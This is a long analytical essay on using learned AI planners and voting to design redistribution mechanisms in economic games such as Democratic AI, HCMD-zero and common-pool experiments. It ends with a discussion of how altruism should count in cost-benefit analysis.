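A rule trained to win votes may sacrifice a minority. Suppose all four players have 10 coins a round, and a mechanism takes 30 coins from one of them over the whole game and gives the other three 10 extra each. If the alternative is a rule that treats everyone alike, the voting formula gives each of the three winners an 80% chance of voting for the mechanism and the loser a 1.5% chance. The loser has only one vote despite losing three times as much as each winner gains, so the mechanism gets an average of 2.4 of the four votes.

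The learned rule can't single out an arbitrary player in this way, because Koster and colleagues built the network to treat players with the same endowments and contributions identically. But it can treat players differently according to their endowments, and the rich player is always in the minority. Only 22% of rich players preferred the learned rule to the libertarian one, but 77% of poor players did, so the learned rule won the vote.

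Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority", but consider it less serious in this case because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, as in real income distributions. They admit that the same method could elsewhere favour a majority at a minority's expense, and suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective, much as laws protect them in a democracy. They see Democratic AI as a way to find proposals for elected representatives to consider, not as a way to govern.

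The first part of this reply assumes that outvoting the rich is acceptable. Many people would agree, particularly when the rich got their coins by chance, but a majority vote doesn't by itself justify it. If three players had 10 coins and one had 2, the same objective of winning votes could favour the three rich players.

Nora's main protection is that she can stop contributing. She holds 10 of the group's 22 coins, so if a rule takes too much from her and she stops, the others lose too. A player with 2 coins among three with 10 each would have far less power, because she could withhold only 2 of the group's 32. The investment game therefore makes majority voting look safer than it would be for minorities who have little that the majority needs.

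The experiment also gave dissenting voters more influence than ordinary majority rule does. A single dissenter still had a one-in-four chance of getting his or her choice for the final rounds, and the program gained as much from a fourth vote in a group as from a third. In a real election, votes beyond a majority don't affect who wins, so training a program to win elections would put less weight on pleasing everyone.

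Adding protections for minorities to the objective could help, but someone would have to decide which minorities to protect and how many votes to give up to protect them. Koster and colleagues present voting as a way for researchers to avoid choosing the objective themselves, and these protections would bring back part of that choice.

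## Learning a mechanism with no assumption about what people want

In Democratic AI, people cast the votes, but the researchers still supplied a formula for how people vote and a rival rule for the program to beat. Balaguer and colleagues built HCMD-zero (HCMD stands for human-centred mechanism design) for the same investment game, and it needs neither. It starts with an untrained network that divides the fund arbitrarily, and learns from how people play and vote.

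### How the method works

HCMD-zero repeats a cycle of four steps.

1. New groups of four people play two ten-round games and vote for the one they preferred. The endowments and the mechanism are the same in both games.
2. Two models learn from the records of this cycle and all earlier ones. One predicts how much each player will contribute, and the other predicts which game each player will vote for.
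3. The program improves the mechanism in simulated elections against itself. Virtual players play one game under the current version and one under a copy of it, then vote. Identical versions split the votes evenly on average, but the program can calculate how a small change in payouts would shift the predicted votes, and it makes the changes that would win more.
4. All the versions so far compete in simulation. If the newest ones no longer win, or win by a negligible margin, the process stops. Otherwise new people play under the latest version.

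The process stopped after seven cycles, which involved 1,656 people in 414 groups. Each group played three games, the third supposedly under the mechanism it had voted for, for a total of 1,242 games. Koster and colleagues had used 4,809 games, including some in which random choices replaced people who had dropped out. The whole study cost about $40,000.

Some of the saving may be due to the earlier study. Balaguer and colleagues used the same game, the same endowments and similar networks, so they already knew the combination could work. They also say the method needs no knowledge of how the environment works, but here the program used the game's formulas to calculate how payouts would affect votes. In an unfamiliar environment, it would have to learn this by trial and error.

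### Learning from luck

People choose between two games played under the same mechanism. The games differ because people don't play the same way twice, and the program learns from these chance differences.

Suppose Nora receives 10 coins a round, the other three players receive 4 each, and the mechanism pays everyone an equal share. Nora contributes 2 coins a round in the first game and, for no particular reason, 7 in the second. The extra 5 coins grow to 8, so each player gets 2 more coins a round. The others will probably vote for the second game, but Nora is 3 coins a round worse off and may vote for the first. The voting model learns from many such votes what kinds of games players prefer, and the contribution model learns how players respond to what they were paid. The program can then use both models to look for payouts that make popular games more likely.

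Balaguer and colleagues modelled contributions and votes separately because people may have different goals when they play and when they vote. Even a selfish player can look inconsistent, because when everyone has the same endowment, that player contributes nothing under equal shares but would vote for a rule that makes everyone contribute. A program that inferred people's goals from their contributions alone might classify this player as having no interest in the fund.

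The voting model adds up each player's endowment, contribution and payout in each round, 120 numbers per game, using learned weights. The game with the higher total is more likely to get the vote. Endowments are the same in both games, so they cancel out, and an extra coin changes a rich player's predicted vote as much as a poor player's. In Koster and colleagues' formula, an extra coin mattered more to the poor. A weighted sum also can't represent Fehr and Schmidt's dislike of inequality, since a person who dislikes inequality welcomes an extra coin for someone who is behind but minds one for someone who is ahead. So the method does assume something about what people want. The assumption was reasonable because the first cycle produced only 292 votes, and a more flexible model might have fitted chance patterns in so few votes rather than preferences.

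Comparing games under one mechanism is also limited because the votes can show which results people liked, but not whether they objected to the rule. Someone who thinks it wrong in principle to treat rich and poor players differently can't express this by choosing between two games that both did so.

The training votes also had no effect on the third game, because both candidates were the same mechanism. Players believed the mechanism changed from game to game, so they had a reason to vote carefully. If they had found out that it didn't, they might not have bothered to vote carefully.

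### A narrow win

Balaguer and colleagues then recruited new people to compare the finished mechanism with the liberal egalitarian rule, which the program had never faced in training. The finished mechanism won 54.3% of the votes, with a p-value just under 0.06.

This is weak evidence that people prefer it. If people had no preference, chance would produce a lead this large nearly 6% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold. The true share could easily be anywhere from about 50% to 59%. Balaguer and colleagues don't say how many people voted in this test. They also report only one run of the seven cycles, so another run might have ended with a more or less popular rule. What the additional voters liked is unclear, because contributions, earnings and equality were about the same under both rules.

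Even so, *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), an overview of research at DeepMind, describes the method's mechanisms as "consistently preferred by human participants over baseline alternatives". The test included only one baseline alternative, and "consistently" is much too strong.

The experiment suggests that a program can start with an arbitrary rule and arrive at one that is about as popular as the best of the standard rules. The rule from Democratic AI had won almost the same share against the same rival, 54.5%. Being able to start from an arbitrary rule could be valuable when nobody knows a good one to begin with.

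The two learned rules are also similar in paying very little to players who contribute a small fraction of their endowment, and HCMD-zero's payments to these players fell over time. When the others had 8 coins and contributed 2, a rich player who contributed nothing got about 17% of the fund in cycle 4 and 6.1% in cycle 7.

### Virtual players go out of date

People behave differently as the mechanism changes, so virtual players trained on old records should gradually become less accurate. Balaguer and colleagues tested this by using older models to predict newer data. On contributions from cycle 4, the cycle 3 model's error was 13.8% higher than the cycle 4 model's, and the cycle 2 model's was 23.3% higher.

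These figures probably exaggerate how much people changed. The researchers tested the cycle 4 model on data it had been trained on. They also trained later models on more data, with 118 groups by cycle 2, 169 by cycle 3 and 270 by cycle 4, and enlarged the network in cycle 4. Later models would probably have done better even if people had kept behaving the same way. A cleaner test would train models of the same size on equal numbers of games from different cycles.

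The designer also has to decide how far to change the mechanism before collecting new data. Larger changes reduce the number of cycles and people needed, but the virtual players must then predict behaviour under rules less like those in the records. Balaguer and colleagues allowed 2,000 updates in each of the first six cycles and 10,000 in the last, so the version that people finally voted on had the most opportunity to differ from anything people had played before.

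### Copying behaviour or assuming a goal

HCMD-zero's virtual players have no goals. They continue patterns in the records, so the model has no way to detect when a new rule would break a pattern. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of telephones, which suddenly spread much faster once enough people had one. A model trained only on the slow early years would not have predicted this.

*The Good Shepherd* took the opposite approach and simulated participants who pursue their own earnings. Balaguer and colleagues trained the mechanism in two loops like those of the AI Economist, but kept it fixed while the participants learned. Four participants started with random contributions and adjusted them over ten steps, each in whatever direction raised their own earnings. The program then added up the group's earnings over all ten steps, changed the mechanism to increase this total, and started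 again with new participants. It did this 5,000 times.

The sum includes the early steps, so the program gains by teaching people quickly as well as by giving them good incentives in the end. Participants who pursue a goal can also respond to a rule that nobody has played before. But as with the AI Economist's workers, their response won't match that of real people who have other goals or learn at a different speed.

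A designer could instead try to infer people's goals from what they do, but different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a designer has records only from games in which the fund pays each player 1.6 coins for every coin they contribute. Selfish players contribute everything, and so do altruistic ones, so the designer can't tell them apart. Now the designer considers equal shares, under which a contributed coin returns 0.4 coins to the player and 0.4 to each of the three others. Selfish players will stop contributing. A player who values others' coins at *a* times their own will continue if 0.4 + 1.2*a* is more than 1, that is, if *a* is above one half. The designer needs to know *a*, but more games under the old rule wouldn't reveal it. A program trained to imitate the players in those games would have the same problem, because everyone in its data contributes everything.

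*Data-Driven Mechanism Design via Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2026) presents a way to design a mechanism without finding out exactly what people want. The designer tries a mechanism, observes what people do, and checks whether any utility functions exist for which this behaviour would be best for the group. If none exist, the designer measures how far the behaviour is from passing the test and adjusts the mechanism to reduce that distance. Snow and Krishnamurthy prove that this process converges on the mechanism with the smallest distance.

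A mechanism can pass this test even if people dislike the results, because the utilities that would make their behaviour best for the group may not be the ones they have. The method also relies on observing people at a Nash equilibrium. If people are still learning, as players in a ten-round game usually are, Snow and Krishnamurthy promise only an improvement for the behaviour observed. Snow and Krishnamurthy also chose the objective, social optimality, themselves.

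People may not have one stable goal to infer. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) presents a planner that learns how participants respond to its rules while inferring a hidden trait of each one, such as a skill or preference, which it assumes is fixed. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied 2,938 people in games with a common fund and equal shares, and estimated in each round whether a person was trying to cooperate or to free ride. About a fifth (21.4%) kept switching between the two, with a close to 50% chance of switching from one round to the next.

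Hausladen and colleagues regard switching as a distinct type of behaviour, but it might be experimentation by people who haven't yet worked out what to do, since longer games had a smaller share of switchers. They made up 41% of players in seven-round games, 34% in ten-round games, 10% in twenty-round games and none in thirty-round games. If so, a designer who treated each switch as a change in what the person wanted would be wrong. The ten-round figure is awkward for both approaches because HCMD-zero's games also had ten rounds.

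### Predicting behaviour under new rules

There is some evidence on which kind of model predicts better in new situations, although most of it comes from simpler decisions than the investment game. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compared economic theories with flexible machine-learning programs at predicting the sure amount of money that people would consider as good as a given lottery. For most groups of people, the programs were slightly more accurate when tested on the same group they had learned from, but the theories were more reliable with a new group. With a new group, the error of a theory in which people can misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains was usually between 1.02 and 2.62 times the lowest achievable, compared with 1.02 to 6.42 times for a popular machine-learning method.

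The flexible programs had no such disadvantage when the new people faced the same lotteries, and did worse mainly when the lotteries were different. This is a problem for a designer who relies on imitation, because a new mechanism gives people new choices. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, cites a similar result for government payments to poor families, where models based on economic theory gave better advice about new places than purely statistical models did.

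Theories can also miss patterns that a flexible program detects. Liang describes a study of simple games in which researchers examined the cases that a machine-learning program predicted correctly and the theory did not. They noticed that people were avoiding risk. When they added risk avoidance to the theory, it predicted as well as the program and still did well on new data. A designer could similarly use virtual players to find what a theory of the participants has left out.

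Language models offer another way of combining the two. Manning and Horton (*General Social Agents*, 2025) instructed copies of GPT-4o to reason about their opponents to different depths, an idea taken from behavioural game theory. They chose the mixture of instructions that best matched fewer than 200 human choices in one game, in which players request an amount of money and get a bonus for asking for exactly one unit less than their opponent. They then generated 883,320 new games, picked 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one each. On average, the simulated players assigned 1.38 times as much probability to people's choices as Nash equilibrium did, and 1.54 times as much as GPT-4o did without the instructions.

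Instructions not based on theory, such as personality types, could match people's choices in one version of the original game but failed in others. This supports using theory when the rules will change. But Manning and Horton predicted only people's first move. A redistribution mechanism depends on how people adapt over many rounds, and a model that is right about the first round can be badly wrong about the tenth, as many language models were in Bin Tareaf's tests.

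### Trying unfinished rules on people

HCMD-zero reduces the risk of bad predictions by returning to real people in every cycle, but those people have to play under unfinished mechanisms. The first 73 groups played under an untrained rule. This does little harm in a game with small stakes, but a town could not assign taxes arbitrarily for a year to see how residents vote. Balaguer and colleagues acknowledge that their method is suitable only where experimenting is safe. They suggest ruling out harmful mechanisms beforehand or starting with one trained on simulated data.

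Both precautions require some of the assumptions the method was meant to avoid. Someone has to decide which mechanisms are harmful, and simulated data have to come from a model of how people behave. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest starting with the mechanism that would be best for rational participants. That would bring back the standard behavioural assumption, but later cycles could correct it. Language models could provide a cheap first round, although later rounds would still need people. Shah and colleagues estimate that a human study comparable to their GPT-4o auctions would cost about $15,000, more than 35 times what they spent on the simulated ones.

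An early mechanism may also have lasting effects. Parents in Haifa kept arriving late after the day-care centres cancelled the fine, so a second policy tried on the same parents would have started from worse behaviour than the first. The DeepMind overview notes this problem for mechanisms that adjust during use. HCMD-zero avoided it by using new participants in every cycle, but a government has to apply each new rule to largely the same people.

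The method also depends on people voting. Players in HCMD-zero could vote for free at the end of a game they were paid to play. *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of five vote on how to divide a common fund. Voting costs each person 0, 1 or 3 of the 10 units they receive each round. If voting is costly, the program learns mostly from people who have the most at stake or can best afford it. Even when everyone votes, a majority can sacrifice a minority's interests, as with Democratic AI.

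### Participants who know they are training a program

Participants may also try to influence the training, as Tacchetti and colleagues warn. Rich players in the investment game could do this by pretending to be harder to please than they are. Nora needs only 10 of the 16 coins that her full contribution produces to keep contributing. If she and the other rich players refuse to contribute whenever they would get less than 14, the virtual rich players will learn to refuse as well. To keep them contributing, a program must then pay them 14, which leaves 2 of the 16 coins for the other three players instead of 6.

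Selfish players had no reason to mislead the mechanism in HCMD-zero. Refusing an offer of 12 would have cost Nora 2 coins, and only later players would have benefited. Residents who expect to live under a mechanism for years have much more to gain from misleading it.

But people may try to influence a program even when they won't benefit. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) asked people to accept or refuse proposed splits of money, and told some of them that their answers would train an AI to make such proposals. Across five experiments, these people changed their behaviour to teach the AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could receive one from it. They continued to behave this way when they returned and played again without training an AI.

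Whether this is a problem depends on what the designer wants to learn. The designer may welcome votes that show how people think a mechanism should treat everyone. But the contribution model has to predict how people will behave after training, and it will be wrong if they behaved differently during training.

Telling people that their choices will train an AI does not change everyone's behavior. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), most people agreed to let their choices train an AI but chose not to read how it would use them. They behaved like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the information refused more unfair offers. Those who read it may already have cared more about fairness. Either way, a designer who asks for consent could get data from two groups that behave differently, and the smaller, better informed group may be trying to influence the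 result.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this kind of manipulation among the unsolved problems of learned mechanisms, and gives the example of bidders who influence how a seller's auction changes over time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses methods for training language models on people's preferences in which participants can't gain by misreporting, and notes that this protection has to be traded off against the quality of the trained model. It also mentions older schemes that use payments to get people to report their opinions truthfully. HCMD-zero could use such a scheme to collect its votes, but the designer would then have to assume that participants care about the payments and care little about anything else they could gain from a false vote.

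## A shared resource where players preferred the less productive rule

HCMD-zero learns from people both how they behave and which results they like. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) learned only behaviour from people and chose the objective themselves, which was to maximise players' total earnings. Their program did this well, but players rated a simpler rule higher, even though groups earned slightly less under it.

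### The game

Four players share a pool that starts with 200 coins. In each round, a mechanism divides the pool among them, and each player keeps some coins and returns the rest. The returned coins grow by 40% and go back into the pool, which never holds more than 200 coins and can't recover once it is empty. The game lasts up to 40 rounds, but players don't know this. Their pay depends only on the coins they have kept by a randomly chosen round, so they have little reason to plan for a particular ending.

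Suppose four players get 50 coins each and return 14, 0, 0 and 28. These 42 coins grow to 58.8, so the pool of 200 loses more than two thirds of its value in one round. To keep it full, the players together have to return about 143 coins, since 143 × 1.4 is about 200. They can therefore keep about 29% of what they receive for as long as the game lasts.

Under equal allocation, every player gets a quarter of the pool, regardless of how much they returned. If Otto returns one more coin, the pool gains 1.4 coins (unless it is already full), and he gets 0.35 of them in the next round. The other three get 1.05 between them and may return part of it, which brings Otto a little more later. If they return half of whatever they get, his coin earns him about 0.74 coins in total, so he earns more by keeping it. He comes out ahead by returning it only if the others return more than about 62%, and even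 then he needs several rounds to recover the coin. A player who sees the others returning less therefore has a reason to do the same.

Under proportional allocation, a player who returned a third of the coins in the last round gets a third of the pool. As long as the pool is below its limit, everyone gets 1.4 times what they returned. Otto can no longer live off the others, but if he returns nothing in one round, he gets nothing in the next, has nothing to return, and never receives a coin again. Returning half of his coins each time only delays this, because the number he receives then shrinks by 30% a round. If he starts with 50 coins, he gets less than one after 11 rounds, and players can return only whole coins.

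### The first experiment

In their preprint, Koster and colleagues report four experiments with people recruited online. The first had 160 groups, 40 for each of four rules: equal allocation, proportional allocation, a half-and-half mixture of the two, and a trained planner. As in Democratic AI, the planner was trained with virtual players, which were themselves trained on more than 500 human games. Unlike the earlier planner, it had a memory, so it could respond to what a player had done earlier.

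| Rule | Gini coefficient of players' takings | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | about 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Half equal, half proportional | about 0.1 | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | just under 0.4 | 60% | 0% |
| Trained planner | just over 0.2 | 65% | probably 55% |

(The preprint gives the last figure as 55% of the games that lasted. But there were 26 of those, and no whole number of games is 55% of 26, while 22 games are exactly 55% of all 40.)

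Players took home least under equal allocation. The low Gini coefficient there is not evidence that the rule worked well, because the pool usually collapsed early and nobody got much. Proportional allocation kept more games going, but never with all four players. The planner's groups took home about 150% more than groups under proportional allocation, the best of the other three rules. They also shared it more equally, although equality was not part of the planner's reward.

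### What the planner did

The planner also cut players off, but usually for only one to five rounds. It then made them a generous offer, presumably to draw them back in. Koster and colleagues support this interpretation by comparing offers with what players returned before and after each offer. Under proportional allocation, an offer depends only on what the player returned in the previous round. Under the planner, offers were most closely related to what players returned in the same round, after seeing the offer. Part of this relationship is automatic, however, because players can't return more than they receive.

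The planner also divided the pool more equally when it was fuller. To check that the size of the pool was the cause, the researchers misreported it to the planner in simulated games. When they understated it by 90%, the planner behaved much like the proportional rule, and when they overstated it, the planner became more egalitarian.

In the planner's games that lasted all 40 rounds, groups that took home more tended to be more equal, whereas under proportional allocation they were less equal. In games with virtual players and up to 1,000 rounds, the pool lasted an average of 271 rounds under the planner, compared with 105 under proportional allocation and 32 under equal allocation. The length of the planner's games varied widely, however.

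### A simpler version

The planner is a neural network, so nobody can tell players exactly what it will do. Koster and colleagues therefore wrote a short rule that imitates it:

offer = *w* × equal share + (1 − *w*) × proportional share, where *w* = (coins in the pool / 200)²².

The large exponent makes the rule almost purely proportional unless the pool is nearly full. The table shows what happens to a player who returned nothing in the last round and so would get nothing under proportional allocation.

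| Coins in the pool | Weight on equal sharing | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 160 | 0.007 | 0.3 |

Players who get nothing therefore have to wait until the others have refilled the pool, and then they receive enough coins to contribute substantially. With an exponent of 1, a pool of only 40 coins would give them 2 coins each, which is too little to contribute much. The exponent is the most important number in this short rule, and it came from human data. The researchers tried many exponents on the virtual players, which were based on that data, and chose 22 because it gave the highest takings.

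The second experiment compared this rule with the planner and with proportional allocation, with 40 groups each. Both the simple rule and the planner produced higher takings than proportional allocation and kept more players active. Takings did not differ significantly between the simple rule and the planner, but the simple rule produced less inequality.

Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning*, simplified a planner in a similar way for a network of simulated players who each share several small pools with their neighbours. Cooperation almost disappeared under equal allocation, while proportional allocation kept it at about half, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. A trained planner got nearly everyone to cooperate, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. It learned to do this in seven of eight training runs when it started by imitating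 simple rules, including one that moved between equal and proportional sharing, but in none of eight when it didn't.

Oin and colleagues could reproduce most of what the planner did by mixing equal sharing, proportional sharing and leaving the coins to the owner of the pool. But even their simplest version uses a separate mixture for each of 14 levels of local wealth. That is much simpler than a neural network, but it would still be hard to explain to the people living under it.

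### Higher takings and lower ratings

Koster and colleagues then trained new virtual players on 990 games, including some played under the first planner and the simple rule. They used these players to train a new planner. In the third experiment, 80 groups played under the new planner and 80 under the simple rule.

Groups under the new planner took home significantly more than groups under the simple rule, but their takings were less equal. The test statistics imply that in a random pair of groups, one under each, the planner's group would have taken home more about 61% of the time, and the simple rule's group would have been more equal about 76% of the time. The simple rule therefore reduced takings only a little and improved equality by more.

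After the second and third experiments, players rated their agreement with eight statements about the "manager" who had divided the pool. They rated the simple rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again. In the published abstract, Koster and colleagues call this rule "more popular among players".

Each group rated only the rule it had played under, although this wording suggests that players compared the two. No player knew that another rule would have produced higher takings, so nobody knowingly gave up money for fairness or clarity. In the Democratic AI experiments, by contrast, people played under both rules before voting, and mostly chose the one that paid them more.

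### Did players want equality?

The simple rule was more equal in both experiments, and players could see this because the screen showed what everyone had kept so far. They may have liked equality for its own sake, but selfish players could have given the same ratings. Suppose the planner leaves one player with 430 coins and the other three with 190 each, while the simple rule leaves everyone with 225. The planner's total is higher (1,000 coins against 900), but three of the four players earn more under the simple rule. The designer measured total coins, whereas the questionnaire gave every player equal weight, so the simple rule could get better ratings even though it produced fewer coins.

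Comparing players who earned the same amount under the two rules could separate these explanations. If they still rated the simple rule higher, their own earnings could not be the reason. The preprint does not report this comparison.

Players may also have objected that the planner sometimes gave nothing to people who had just returned a sizeable amount. Under the simple rule, a player who returns a quarter of the coins gets a quarter of the pool, however full it is. Someone who had returned 30 coins and then received nothing could reasonably call the planner unfair, even if the total was higher and the final shares were fairly equal.

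### Or did they want an explanation?

Koster and colleagues deliberately told players less about the planner than about the simple rule. Players under the simple rule read that when there were many flowers (the game's name for coins in the pool), the manager would tend to give them to everyone, and when there were few, it would tend to give more to those who had returned the most. Players under the planner read only that it aimed to let everyone make as much money as possible.

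It is therefore unsurprising that players found the simple rule easier to understand, and this does not show that the rule itself is clearer. The explanation also left out the exponent. A player might well think that 160 flowers out of 200 are "a lot" and expect equal shares, but the rule is almost entirely proportional at that point. The researchers could have described the planner just as roughly, by saying that it excludes people briefly, readmits them generously and shares more equally when the pool is full.

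Explaining a rule can also make it seem fairer. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) examines this for participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how a city should spend part of its budget. The usual "greedy" method funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. The method of equal shares gives every voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it together. When the researchers explained the methods in detail, the average fairness rating of equal shares rose from 0.54 to 1.03, but the greedy method's rose only from about 0.11 to 0.16. Explaining the simple rule could therefore have raised its fairness rating too, though perhaps only slightly, as with the greedy method.

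The same comparison also supports the view that people value equality. According to *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023), equal shares produces more equal results than the greedy method, but gives slightly lower average satisfaction and is harder to explain. Preferences for equality and for clarity therefore favour different methods here, whereas both favoured the simple rule in the common-pool experiments. Participants who read the detailed explanation understood equal shares less well than the greedy method, but still rated equal shares as fairer and more trustworthy. In a field trial of a related method, *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) found that most participants accepted the procedure as fair without fully understanding it. People don't seem to need to fully understand a rule to approve of it, though some participants may simply have trusted the organisers.

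The second common-pool experiment comes closer to testing whether an explanation is enough to make players like a rule, because the researchers explained the proportional rule as well. But that rule shut people out permanently and produced lower takings, so a poor rating would show only that an explanation can't make players like a bad rule. A better experiment would explain both the planner and the simple rule to some groups and neither to others.

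The fourth experiment shows that people can cooperate under a rule that nobody has explained to them. Forty groups played three games in a row under the new planner, and another forty did so under proportional allocation. The proportional groups got extra instructions, including that the pool would last if everyone kept 29%. Even so, their takings fell from the first game to the third, while takings in the planner's groups rose. Judging by the test statistics, a random group under the planner would have beaten a random proportional group about 64% of the time in the first game and 89% in the third. Players may also come to like a planner more as they get used to it, but this experiment had no questionnaire and did not include the simple rule.

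The evidence doesn't show how much each of these motives contributed. The explanation probably accounts for much of the difference in how well players thought they understood the rules. The fairness ratings are harder to interpret, because the simple rule was also more equal and more predictable in how it treated people who returned coins.

### How much people will give up for clarity

Outside the game, people say they want to understand automated decisions. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked people how important it was for various AI systems to be explainable, even if they were accurate. In representative American and British samples, answers averaged about 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. People considered explanations more important when the stakes were high and when a system allocated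 something scarce, such as vaccines. But when they had to choose between an explainable system and an accurate one, they put accuracy first, especially in those cases.

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports a different result for two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members who discussed the question for five days. The jurors also favoured accuracy in healthcare, but in other areas they considered explanations at least as important. The sample of 36 was small, although the jurors had much more time to think than survey respondents do. How much people will give up for an explanation therefore seems to depend on what the decision is about. Neither study shows how people would weigh an explanation against their own income from a shared pool.

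Tacchetti and colleagues write that policies gain legitimacy by being transparent and interpretable, and that powerful learned systems may be unable to offer this. But in the common-pool game, the designer could choose a rule that fits on one line and give up only a small part of the takings. A city could publish such a rule, and residents could check whether the city was following it.

The training could not reveal that players would prefer this rule, because the virtual players modelled only how many coins people return, not what people think of the manager. They predicted takings and inequality well, even under the simple rule, which the first set had not been trained on. Koster and colleagues showed in simulations that penalising inequality in the planner's reward made it more egalitarian but lowered takings. To penalise the planner for seeming unfair or confusing, they would first have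 had to collect people's ratings and train a model to predict them, much as Democratic AI did with votes.

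## Which wants should count

Even a designer who could measure everything people want would have to decide which wants to include in the objective. That decision is hardest when people want someone else to benefit or be harmed.

### Ann's safety and Ben's concern

Ann and her neighbour Ben (a different Ben from the one at the auction) can have a dangerous junction near their houses rebuilt for 100. The extra safety is worth 60 to Ann and 30 to Ben. Ben also cares about Ann and values a benefit to her half as much as the same benefit to himself, so her safety is worth another 30 to him. An analyst who adds everything up gets 60 + 30 + 30 = 120 and approves the project.

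But the analyst counted Ben's pleasure at Ann's benefit and left out his regret at what she has to pay. Suppose Ann pays 60, which is all the project is worth to her, and Ben pays the other 40. Ann is then as well off as before. If Ben cares about her whole situation, he gets no satisfaction on her behalf, and he has paid 40 for safety worth 30. Charging Ann less doesn't help, because each unit that Ben pays in her place costs him one unit and gives him only half a unit of satisfaction. However they split the bill, at least one of them ends up worse off.

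Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, concludes that analysts should normally add up a project's private values (what it is worth to each person for his or her own sake) and leave out the value people place on each other's enjoyment. Milgrom (1993), in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?*, reached the same conclusion. Bergstrom uses a common test of a public project, which is whether its cost could be shared so that somebody is better off and nobody is worse off. If people care about others in a way that respects what those others want for themselves, a project passes this test whenever its private values add up to more than its cost.

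*On Misrepresentation of Altruistic Preferences in Discrete-Choice Experiments* (Johansson and Kriström, 2021) explains why the extra value disappears. If everyone pays exactly what a project is worth to them, nobody's well-being changes, so a person who cares about others' well-being has no gain in it to pay for. This holds for any number of people and projects of any size.

The result depends on what Ben cares about. If he wants Ann to be safe and doesn't mind what she pays, her payment no longer offsets his satisfaction. With Ann paying 60 and Ben 40, he gets 30 from his own safety and 30 from Ann's, so he comes out 20 ahead. The table shows the most the two could pay in total without either being worse off.

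| What Ben cares about, apart from himself | Most they could pay |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 |
| Ann's safety and money, both at half weight | 90 |
| Ann's safety at half weight, her money at a quarter | 105 |
| Only Ann's safety, at half weight | 120 |
| Only Ann's money, at half weight | 60 |

Jones-Lee (1991) proves in *Altruism and the value of other people's safety* that analysts should count people's concern for others' safety in full only if those people are indifferent to everything else that affects the others' well-being. The last row shows the opposite case, in which Ben would rather Ann kept her money. Long points out in *Estimating an Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life* that adding up private values in this case makes the project look better than it is.

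The choice can make a big difference. Bergstrom cites a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, in which people said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone. Some of people's concern for others does seem to be the kind that counts. In an experiment by Jacobsson, Johannesson and Borgquist, people who could give a smoker with diabetes either money or nicotine patches gave mostly patches. But we can't tell from this how much to add for a road junction. The EPA Science Advisory Board, which advises the US Environmental Protection Agency, concluded that there was too little evidence to adjust values for altruism.

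### Asking Ben

Surveys can bring the double counting back without anyone noticing. Suppose an interviewer asks Ben whether he would accept a bill of a given size if Ann had to pay the same. A bill of 40 would cost him 10 more than his own safety is worth to him, but it would leave Ann 20 better off, which is worth 10 to him, so he says yes to any bill up to 40. Ann, who cares only about herself, says yes up to 60. Their answers add up to 100, which would justify spending up to 100 on a project worth 90.

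In Johansson and Kriström's example, which has the same proportions, an altruist whose true value is 198 would accept a bill of up to about 264. If the other person would lose by paying the same bill, the altruist's answer is too low instead. The interviewer could tell Ben that everyone will pay exactly what the project is worth to them, and ask him to name his own figure. But people who can name any figure have a reason to exaggerate or understate it, so this question lacks the protection against strategic answers that a yes-or-no question can offer. Bergstrom suggests asking people what they would pay for their own benefit alone, which is simpler but leaves out Ben's concern even when it should count.

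In *Citizen Preferences and BCA*, Beeson, Chilton and colleagues try to count concern for others correctly without first working out what kind it is. They ask what a person would pay without knowing which member of the group they will be. Someone who might be either Ann or Ben has to consider both people's benefits and both bills. Suppose Ann and Ben care about each other in the same way. The method correctly values the project at 90 if each cares about the other's whole situation at half weight, and at 135 if each cares only about the other's safety, since Ann's concern for Ben adds another 15. However, the proof assumes that everyone cares about others to the same degree, and survey respondents would have to be good at imagining themselves as somebody else.

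Good projects can also fail a test based on private values. *Non-paternalistic altruism and welfare economics* (Flores, 2002) shows that this can happen when a project changes how people want income to be distributed. Suppose a disabled woman has little money and could do little with more, because she can't leave her house. A ramp might cost more than she could pay, so it would fail the test. But once she had the ramp, money would be far more useful to her, and a neighbour who would not have given her any before might gladly do so. The ramp and the gift together could leave them both better off.

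Bergstrom accepts that such cases exist, but proves a more limited result. Suppose that initially no gift of money could make both giver and receiver better off. Then, under standard assumptions about preferences and costs, more of a public good can benefit everyone only if private values at least equal the cost of a small increase. Private values therefore remain a good guide to whether to provide more or less of a good, even if they can give the wrong answer on a large project.

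### Counting every want

None of this shows that concern for others is a worse reason than self-interest for wanting something. Ben's concern adds nothing in the first calculation because his regret cancels his pleasure. An economist can therefore avoid double counting and still believe that every want should count, whatever the reason for it.

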